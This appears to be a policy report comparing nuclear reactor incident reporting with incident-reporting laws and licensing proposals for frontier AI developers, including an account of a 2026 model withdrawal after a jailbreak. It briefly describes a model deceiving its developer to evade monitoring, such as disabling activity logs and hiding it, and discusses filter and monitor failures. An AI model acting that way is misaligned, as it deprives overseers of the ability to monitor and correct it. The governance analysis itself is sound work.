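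One explanation is that plants usually shut down before the NRC has to order it. Technical specifications require many shutdowns, and licensees often agree to others. FirstEnergy's president told the Inspector General that the company would have shut Davis-Besse down before December 31 if the NRC had called. In November 2001 the NRC noted that a commitment to shut down would make the order unnecessary. The NRC never issued the draft order, but it helped bring the shutdown forward by six weeks.

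The cost of lost power probably also matters. At $40 a megawatt-hour, losing Davis-Besse's 882 megawatts for 47 days would mean about $40 million in lost sales. FirstEnergy also warned the NRC that a shutdown that fall might affect the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio. The head of the reactor office said it was proper to consider such costs if the plant remained safe. GAO found no record showing whether they determined the NRC's decision. But the NRC later kept Davis-Besse shut for two years at far greater expense, so cost does not seem to stop it from keeping a plant closed once it has clear evidence of danger.

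The NRC seems reluctant to act when the evidence is less clear. One senior official told the Inspector General that because litigation was a heavy burden, the agency tried to position itself for "a guaranteed win." At Davis-Besse, this created what GAO called a Catch-22, because the NRC wanted proof of a leak that it could get only by shutting the plant down. NIRS, an antinuclear group, accused the agency of knowingly violating its own safety policies.

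The NRC probably issues few orders mostly because licensees shut down first, since a licensee that expects to lose has little reason to wait for an order. The NRC's reluctance to issue orders better explains the seven-week delay at Davis-Besse, where the staff had a lawful order ready and strong evidence from six similar reactors.

Revocation also risks leaving the fuel without qualified people to look after it. Fuel still needs cooling after a reactor shuts down, and the people who know the plant best usually work for the licensee. The Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to take back the fuel and, in extreme cases, to enter the plant and operate it, but the agency has no crews of its own to do so. In *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy's License for Davis-Besse Reactor*, the consumer group Public Citizen called for the company to lose its license altogether. If the NRC instead keeps the reactor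 shut and leaves the license in place, it can prevent the company from running the plant while still holding it responsible for the fuel.

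## Incident-reporting duties and license-like controls on frontier AI developers

No US law requires a company to get a license before it trains or releases an AI model. California, New York and the European Union have laws requiring frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report certain incidents. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force one developer, Anthropic, to withdraw two models, and no reporting law was involved.

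### Three reporting duties

According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law took effect the following January and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties and all of its fines apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they aligned some key definitions but left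 significant differences elsewhere.

The EU's AI Act requires incident reports from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which by default means models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The act sets no fixed deadline for reports, so the deadlines in the table come from the code.

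| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duty from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| What is reportable | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Critical safety incidents, largely as in California | "Serious incidents": death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment |
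| Must harm have occurred? | For three of the four kinds | Largely as in California | Yes under the act, but the code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from identifying the incident | "Without undue delay" under the act; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable public safety authority | Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
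| Publicity | Reports exempt from the public records law; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Annual reports by a new state office | Confidential |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can a report cost the developer permission to operate? | No | No | Not by itself, but the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |

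Three of California's four kinds of incident require actual harm. Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about, a term limited by law to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

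The remaining kind of reportable incident requires no harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. For example, the developer might well have to report a model that switched off its activity log during ordinary office work and hid this from the engineers. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

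Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and the developer finds out on March 3. California's law requires the developer to report the theft only if it injures somebody. A developer that has signed the EU code would apparently have to send a first report by March 8, because the code sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches and names the theft of weights as an example. It would then have to update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

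The required contents also differ from those of a reactor licensee's report. A California report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the code section that CounselStack reproduces. The developer does not have to give the cause or say what it will change. Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. These summaries may be more informative than the incident reports, but they are also confidential.

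The California Legislature also required the office to set up a way for the public to report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the state can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. But other developers have no right to see them, so a company that discovers a new kind of failure may be the only one to learn from it.

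Neither California nor the EU appears to have published a count of the incident reports it has received. California's first yearly summary is due in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether developers have had no reportable incidents, have failed to report them, or have reported dozens.

### What the regulators can do with a report

In California only the attorney general can seek a fine, and New York's attorney general will have a similar power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* adds that private parties cannot sue under the New York act. The fines are for failing to report or making false statements, and they are small for companies as large as the frontier developers. Neither state can use its law to order a model off the market.

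The European Commission has more power. For a provider with €20 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. An incident report could start this process, but the Commission would have to decide that the measure was necessary and appropriate. The act does not specify any incident that requires a recall.

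### Federal attempts to override the states

The state laws may not last in their current form. On December 11, 2025, the White House ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and said states with "onerous" laws could lose some federal broadband money, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress intervenes.

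On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would override state laws on AI development for three years. The federal duties that would replace them borrow heavily from the California and New York laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The override applies to state rules "specifically regulating the development of" AI, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers a duty to report what a model did after release.

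The draft had not become law by early December 2026. Both states have prepared for federal rules. New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, and California's law has a similar provision. If both states accepted a federal standard, a developer could send one report to the federal government instead of reporting separately to three governments.

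### Voluntary access before release

The federal government's approach began with cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directed agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models."

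Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. Public release could come later still. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

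The order does not require incident reporting, and a model's designation depends on its capabilities, whether or not an incident has occurred. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers or who has access to it. The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Even if it covered them, the developers of the leading Chinese open models would be unlikely to offer a 30-day preview.

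### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026, a week after the order. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company shut off both models for all customers to ensure compliance, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). On June 30, Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable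 way to check users' nationality in real time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce requires an export license; Anthropic disables both models |
| June 23 | A customer sues to overturn the requirement |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners using Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

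Lutnick cited as legal grounds a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times.

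Officials later gave varying reasons for the export controls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. A source close to Anthropic disputed the account of the company's conduct, saying that the government gave no details in its first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company did not refuse to fix anything.

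In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said the rules did not require them to.

Anthropic also defended itself on technical grounds in its June 30 post. The Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published an assessment that contradicts it.

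To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Among other commitments, it agreed to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to notify the government when it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. The notification commitment is the closest thing to a federal incident-reporting duty that came out of the episode, but it covers one company, sets no deadline and leaves Anthropic to judge what is significant.

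### Was there a reportable incident?

No predefined type of incident triggered the withdrawal. The executive order lists no incidents, and the government had not published a test for when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify removing a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" for this reason.

On the public facts, the jailbreak would not have been reportable under SB 53 either. Nobody had stolen the weights or been hurt, and the model had not deceived its developer. The EU definition also requires harm, and Anthropic knew of none. So the most drastic federal action against a frontier model so far concerned an event that the developer probably had no duty to report. California would require a developer to report a theft of weights that later led to a death, but the state could not use SB 53 to stop the developer from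 operating.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Each jailbreak would be scored on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. But the government has not adopted the scale, and a company that scores jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to score them low.

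### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for the withdrawal is weak in places. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters thought the department lacked it.

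The regulations treat the "release" of technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this rule covers using an AI model, because a user who types a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. The department could reply that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay compares this to working out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. That is also possible with effort, yet the regulations don't count giving the runnable version to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

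The military intelligence regulation also fits poorly, because it concerns particular countries and Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from everywhere. The customer that sued, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, argued that the department had exceeded its authority. Now that the controls have been lifted, a court may never decide whether it did.

### A license in all but name?

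On June 26, OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners instead of releasing it to everyone as planned, and said the government had asked it to. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that these steps amount to licensing without a law, because the government decides which models need attention, who may use them first and when the public gets them. Conner also warns that an administration could secretly use this power to favor its friends, and cites the Trump administration's separate legal fight with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

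The administration can answer that its framework is voluntary and that OpenAI agreed to the delay. Kessler weakened that answer at the July hearing when he said companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. A developer that expects such a letter has good reason to wait for approval, so the description seems about right for the largest US developers.

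This works like a license, but a developer has no published standard to meet and no permit to point to if the government later changes its mind. A reactor licensee ordered to shut down immediately can at least demand a hearing and make the NRC staff defend the evidence. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as long as Congress writes a transparent and fair process into law.

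### Bills in Congress

A true licensing system would need such a law. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. If courts also treat a model's code or output as protected speech, the law would need clear standards for refusal, quick decisions and a right to go to court.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which comes close to a licensing system for frontier AI. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and ban the deployment of advanced AI systems whose developers did not take part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

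The bill would require developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them, so it is not quite a licensing law. It defines "adverse AI incidents," which include loss of control and a model's scheming against its operators. The definition mainly guides what the department should test for. Developers would not have to report each incident as it happened, and the bill has no procedure for suspending a model because of one. It does require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing.

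The same two senators had proposed going further in 2023. Their framework for a US AI law called for an independent body to license developers of sophisticated models, with licenses conditional on, among other things, a program for reporting adverse incidents. The senators did not say which incidents should lead to a license being suspended.

Conner also mentions two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address these issues. Conner proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not appear to have left committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

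## Which features of reactor reporting could work in a frontier AI license

Members of Congress have drafted three bills that would let the federal government block the release of a dangerous AI model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a reactor license because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

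A license would also need rules for when a safeguard fails or a model behaves unexpectedly after release. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and rail, to see which designs might suit AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists tools that nuclear and other safety-critical industries use, such as planned audits and redundant defenses, but warns that they can be difficult to carry over to AI.

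### A filter off for nine days

Suppose a company holds a license for an AI model that millions of people use. The company relies on two safeguards to keep the model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. A filter blocks dangerous requests, and a monitor stops dangerous answers before the user sees them. On March 2, a faulty software update switches off the filter. An engineer notices on March 11 and switches it back on that afternoon. The company knows of no misuse.

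If the license required reports only of actual harm, the company would have nothing to report, whether or not the monitor was working. California's law would not require a report either, because nobody has died and the model did not deceive its developer.

Reactor licensees must call the NRC within eight hours about a condition that could have prevented a safety function from being performed. Under a similar AI rule, a company would have to call if it could no longer keep dangerous help from reaching users. If its filter was off for nine days but a redundant monitor was working, the company would not have to call, because the exception for redundant equipment would apply. It might still have to file a written report if the license allowed the filter to be off for only 24 hours. The nine days would then be a breach, as when a plant runs too long with one broken diesel generator.

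If the monitor was also off, or the company never had one, the filter's failure removed the protection entirely. The company would have to call within eight hours of the engineer's discovery and also send a written report.

| Reporting rule | Monitor working | No working monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-based report | None | None |
| Reactor-style call | None | Within eight hours |
| Reactor-style written report | For exceeding the time limit | For exceeding the time limit and losing the protection |

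The exception depends on good evidence that the monitor can do the job alone. The monitor might cover the company's own app but not the version that other businesses build into their products, which would leave some users without it. A disguised request that gets past the filter may also lead to an answer that gets past the monitor, particularly if the company trained both on the same examples. Similarly, a bad lubricant used in two pumps can cause both to fail.

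The company might argue that the model itself is a backup because it is trained to refuse such requests. At Fermi 2, a separate cooling system still worked when the injection system's valve stuck, but the licensee still had to call the NRC. An AI regulator could likewise require a company to report despite trained refusals, because users often find ways around them.

The reactor rule's exemption for restored equipment should not carry over. A licensee does not have to call about a lost safety function if the equipment works again by the time anyone discovers the problem. This makes sense for a cooling pump because the danger ends when the pump works again. But if the model gave someone usable instructions on March 5, that person still has them after the filter is restored on March 11. An AI developer should have to call even if it discovers the gap after the filter is working again.

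Most of the events a regulator could learn from cause no harm. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. Yet *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. Requiring developers to report near misses could bring a flood of trivial reports like the one the NRC faced in the early 1980s. The redundancy exception would help, because developers would not have to call about every brief fault that another safeguard covered.

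A trigger based on lost safeguards also works only if somebody notices the loss. Reactor licensees find many hidden faults through tests required by their technical specifications, and developers could test much more often. If a program had sent the filter a few known dangerous requests every hour, the company would have learned of this fault within an hour instead of nine days. Automated checks still miss many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

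### Who writes the list of safeguards

The example assumes that the license specifies the filter and how long it may be off. A reactor's technical specifications do this for pumps and generators, but frontier AI has no comparable agreed baseline.

One proposed substitute is a government hazard scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies and the national laboratories define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities. They would have six months to publish the levels, which is very little time to settle questions that developers disagree on. The first version might therefore be too general to determine whether nine days without a filter is acceptable.

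The developer could instead write the baseline. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) uses the NRC's system as one precedent and proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. The case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the company had claimed that the filter stops novices from getting help with weapons, the nine-day gap would weaken that claim, so the company might have to report it even with the monitor working.

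Ortega's definition can cover dangers that nobody listed in advance. But it also gives a developer a reason to claim as little as possible, since each claim creates something to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review the case before release and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Ortega doesn't specify how much an event has to weaken a claim before it must be reported, and companies and regulators would probably argue about this often.

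A well-written case also does not guarantee that people look for problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing risks in frontier AI, cites research that found Japan's system of nuclear regulation before the Fukushima accident encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while they followed the formal procedures.

Frequent changes make any baseline harder to maintain. A reactor keeps much the same design for decades, while a developer may change a filter every week and replace the model within months. The license could therefore require the developer to always have a tested safeguard that blocks a given kind of request, without naming the software, and to test again after every change. A safeguard can still pass the test and fail against requests that the testers did not think of.

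The SAFE AI Act takes a blunter approach. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, points out that under related proposals to pause AI systems that improve themselves, it is unclear whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as self-improvement. A limit on capability growth would need equally careful definitions.

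### The call and the written report

Setting shorter deadlines for more urgent events, as the NRC does, requires the agency to have someone who can answer at night and knows what to do. Ortega proposes a single 24-hour deadline for AI incidents, to give developers time to consult experts, and a telephone line staffed around the clock.

Graded deadlines would fit the range of AI incidents better than a single deadline. A developer might have one hour to report an ongoing theft of a model's weights, eight hours to report the loss of all safeguards against weapons requests, and 60 days to report a breach that a backup safeguard contained. In the filter case, officials could use an early report to warn other developers with the same software, or to ask the company to suspend the service until it had checked the repair. If the agency has no staff who can act on early reports, short deadlines mostly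 just burden engineers.

The two-step process of a quick call followed by a full analysis should transfer easily. Wei and Heim think it may suit severe AI incidents because AI systems are complex and investigations take time. The option to retract a report would also be useful. If the company called about the filter and then found that the monitor had covered every user, it could retract the report and explain why, as the Fermi licensee did.

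In the written report, the company would have to explain why the update switched off the filter, why no test caught this for nine days, whether the monitor was working, and what it will change. Unlike a reactor licensee, it could also replay the nine days by running the stored requests through the repaired filter. Suppose the filter would have blocked 400 of them, and the monitor stopped 360 of the answers. Staff could then read the other 40 answers to see what the model told those users, and a finding of "no known misuse" would rest on that review as well as on a lack of complaints.

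This works only if the company kept the requests. Some business customers may not allow this, and stored conversations create privacy risks. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover people's identities even from data a company has tried to anonymize. A license might require developers to keep a record for a limited time, under strict access rules, but any gap in the record would leave part of the question unanswered.

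A model's misbehavior will be harder to explain than a disconnected wire or a bad setting, which a technician can find. Ortega notes that current tools cannot reliably explain why a model gave a particular answer. A reactor licensee must give the cause of a failure only "if known," and AI developers would probably need that exception much more often.

### What to publish

The NRC's public event lists do little harm, because few people could use the news of a stuck valve against a plant. But if the government announced that a model's weapons filter was down before the company had repaired it, the news could attract people who want the model's help with weapons. Wei and Heim distinguish security weaknesses, which can be risky to share, from safety hazards, which others need to know about so they can learn from them.

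Developers also compete more directly than most reactor owners. Wei and Heim note that AI companies have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data, some of which investigators may need. The agency could warn other developers in confidence immediately, then publish a shorter account after the repair, without details that would help an attacker. It should set the publication date in advance, perhaps 60 days after the call, because the company will often want to wait. The agency may also want to wait. Wei and Heim warn that regulators can avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad.

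Under most current AI laws, incident reports are confidential. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of countries' rules, checks whether official records on specific incidents are published and whether reporting explicitly covers near misses.

### Inspection without a core damage probability

In the case without a working monitor, an AI agency could try a calculation like the NRC's conditional core damage probability (CCDP) to decide what kind of inspection to send. Suppose that 400 dangerous requests reached the model and that 1 in 100 came from someone who meant harm, which makes four people. Suppose the model's answer gave each of them between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of carrying out an attack they could not have managed without it. Multiplying these numbers puts the probability that the monitoring gap leads to an attack between 0.004 and 0.000004.

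On the NRC's scale, the high estimate would point to an incident investigation team and the low one to a special inspection. An AI agency would need its own thresholds, but estimates a thousandfold apart would span most of any useful scale. The NRC can count how often diesel generators fail to start, but nobody has a comparable record of how often a chatbot's answer determines whether an attack succeeds. Attackers also change their methods when defenses improve.

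The agency could instead use yes-or-no criteria, as the NRC does for events that it can't sensibly quantify. It could ask whether every safeguard against this kind of request failed, whether one cause disabled several of them, and whether other developers could have the same fault. The filter case might need only a routine check of the company's repair if a monitor was working, but otherwise the agency would probably send a team. The weakness of such criteria, as at the NRC, is that they leave a lot to judgment.

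A frontier AI license would also need inspectors, since few or no government inspectors work inside AI companies as the NRC's resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give federal examiners full access to facilities and models. If a license covered six developers, two resident inspectors at each would be only twelve people, but it would be hard to find twelve who understand the systems and would choose to work for the government over the companies that also want to hire them.

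Under the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, independent organizations would do the checking. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Hashim and colleagues. Private auditors may be easier to find, but an auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that audits should be mandatory and independent. It also wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

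### Silence, falsehood and credit for honesty

Congress could fairly easily copy the NRC's penalties for missing and false reports, and there is some evidence that reporting duties change behavior. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

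The wording of an exemption can determine which events go unreported. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also stolen the key. In states that changed their laws to require reporting in those cases, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. An AI developer might use an exemption for "partly available" safeguards in the same way, so the license should say what a backup must be able to do.

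A penalty also has little effect if nobody can prove what happened. Wei and Heim warn that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. An AI license would therefore need a record-keeping duty like the one for reactors, covering changes to safeguards, test results and the times each safeguard was off. Fines would have to exceed California's maximum of $1 million per violation to matter much to a company with billions in revenue.

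Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people report less when a report can get them fined. Reactor reporting does serve both, probably because most honest reports bring no fine. An AI license could likewise promise no fine for a first safeguard failure that the company found itself, reported on time and fixed. Unlike the NRC, which gives credit only for finding a problem, an AI agency could also give credit for reporting it.

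Some people who know about near misses will be afraid to report them through their employer. Pilots and other aviation workers can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA does not regulate airlines, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses it as an example.

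But only 23 of about 800 companies took part in an attempt to copy the system for US railroads. AI may be more like rail in this respect. Wei and Heim note that the labor unions that help run some aviation programs hardly exist at AI companies, and that competition may discourage sharing. A confidential channel for AI workers would be worth trying, but it shouldn't replace the mandatory reports.

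### Deciding about the license

License action is the easiest feature to copy in principle, because it depends on a law rather than on technical knowledge. The law would state the grounds for an order, require the agency to give its reasons, and let the company demand a hearing. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) proposes a new agency and names the NRC among the precedents. The new agency could issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably subject to court review, but Sunstein is unsure whether it should also issue licenses. A bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

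In the filter case, if the monitor was working, the company's license would probably stay unchanged. The agency would record a minor violation and expect the company to add an hourly test. Without a working monitor, the agency might send a letter recording the company's commitments. It could also order a license change requiring two independent safeguards. Suspension would make sense if managers knew the filter was off and kept the service running, or if the company could not show that its repair worked. Nine days without a filter would hardly be enough on its own to justify revoking the license.

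The license could also require the company to take the model offline if both safeguards were off for more than, say, an hour, much as technical specifications require reactors to shut down. A hosted model is physically easier to shut down than a reactor because no fuel needs cooling afterwards. Anthropic took two models offline in June 2026. But hospitals and other businesses may rely on a model, so a sudden shutdown could also cause harm.

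The NRC can stop a reactor because the reactor is in one place. If a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, suspending the license stops only the developer's own service. The AI licensing agency could set strict conditions for publishing weights and for protecting private ones. But it would have to judge a model's danger correctly before release, because it couldn't recall the weights afterward. Ortega leaves openly published models outside the proposal but suggests that whoever hosts a copy could report incidents. Some hosts will be anonymous or abroad, and people running a stolen copy are unlikely to report anything.

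*Catastrophic Liability* notes that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to provide adequate security. A similar rule for AI would give developers a strong reason to protect model weights from theft, although it could not bring stolen copies back.

### When the harm happens far away

Reactor licensees can measure a radioactive release at the edge of the site, but the first to notice harm from AI may be a doctor, a bank or the police, who may not know which model was involved. Wei and Heim suggest looking at pesticide reporting, where farm workers, poison centers, doctors and several government agencies all contribute. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), Robusto proposes a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, which could similarly gather reports from many sources. The hub would receive many reports that it couldn't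 check, and it might receive no reports about someone who used a model's advice in secret.

Incident counts can also mislead because, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out, they don't distinguish a more harmful system from a more widely used one. If one model has 30 incidents among 300 million users and another has 10 among 20 million, the second has fewer incidents but five times as many per user. To calculate rates, as the NRC does for scrams, an AI agency would need developers to report how much people use each model and in what settings.

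Sidhu and colleagues also ask how to count a failure that affects many people or many separate deployments. The filter fault, for example, could count as one incident or as 400. The reactor approach suggests filing one report for each cause and including the number of affected requests. This keeps the paperwork manageable, but the public summary should also give the number.

### A license, or only reports?

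The best argument for a license is that reports may come too late. If one failure could kill thousands of people, the government needs some control before release, as it does with reactors. *Catastrophic Liability* calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), some researchers want to copy the principle that a developer must show certain risks are below set limits. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the government can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

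People who favor starting with reporting doubt that anyone can assess a general-purpose model well enough before its release. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks depend on how people use a model and appear only after release. Because this limits what testing before release can achieve, they recommend a system for reporting adverse events. An earlier proposal from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, combined shared reporting standards with a board to investigate serious incidents. Neither proposal requires a license, and the government could probably carry out either one much sooner than it could set up a licensing agency.

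A reporting law can carry penalties without a license, as California's does. A license adds agreed limits and the power to stop an operation. At Davis-Besse, even a draft order was enough to bring the inspection forward. In the filter case, an agency that could only fine the company might not be able to get it to suspend the service while the repair was checked.

Other people would give much of the job to existing bodies or the industry. Lorica generally prefers to regulate AI through existing sector laws. This could work for a medical chatbot, where health regulators already have a role, but no sector regulator is clearly responsible for a general model's weapons filter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July that the industry and the administration could converge on a regulator modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers.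 Such a body might find it easier to hire experts, but it would have to be willing to discipline the companies behind it.

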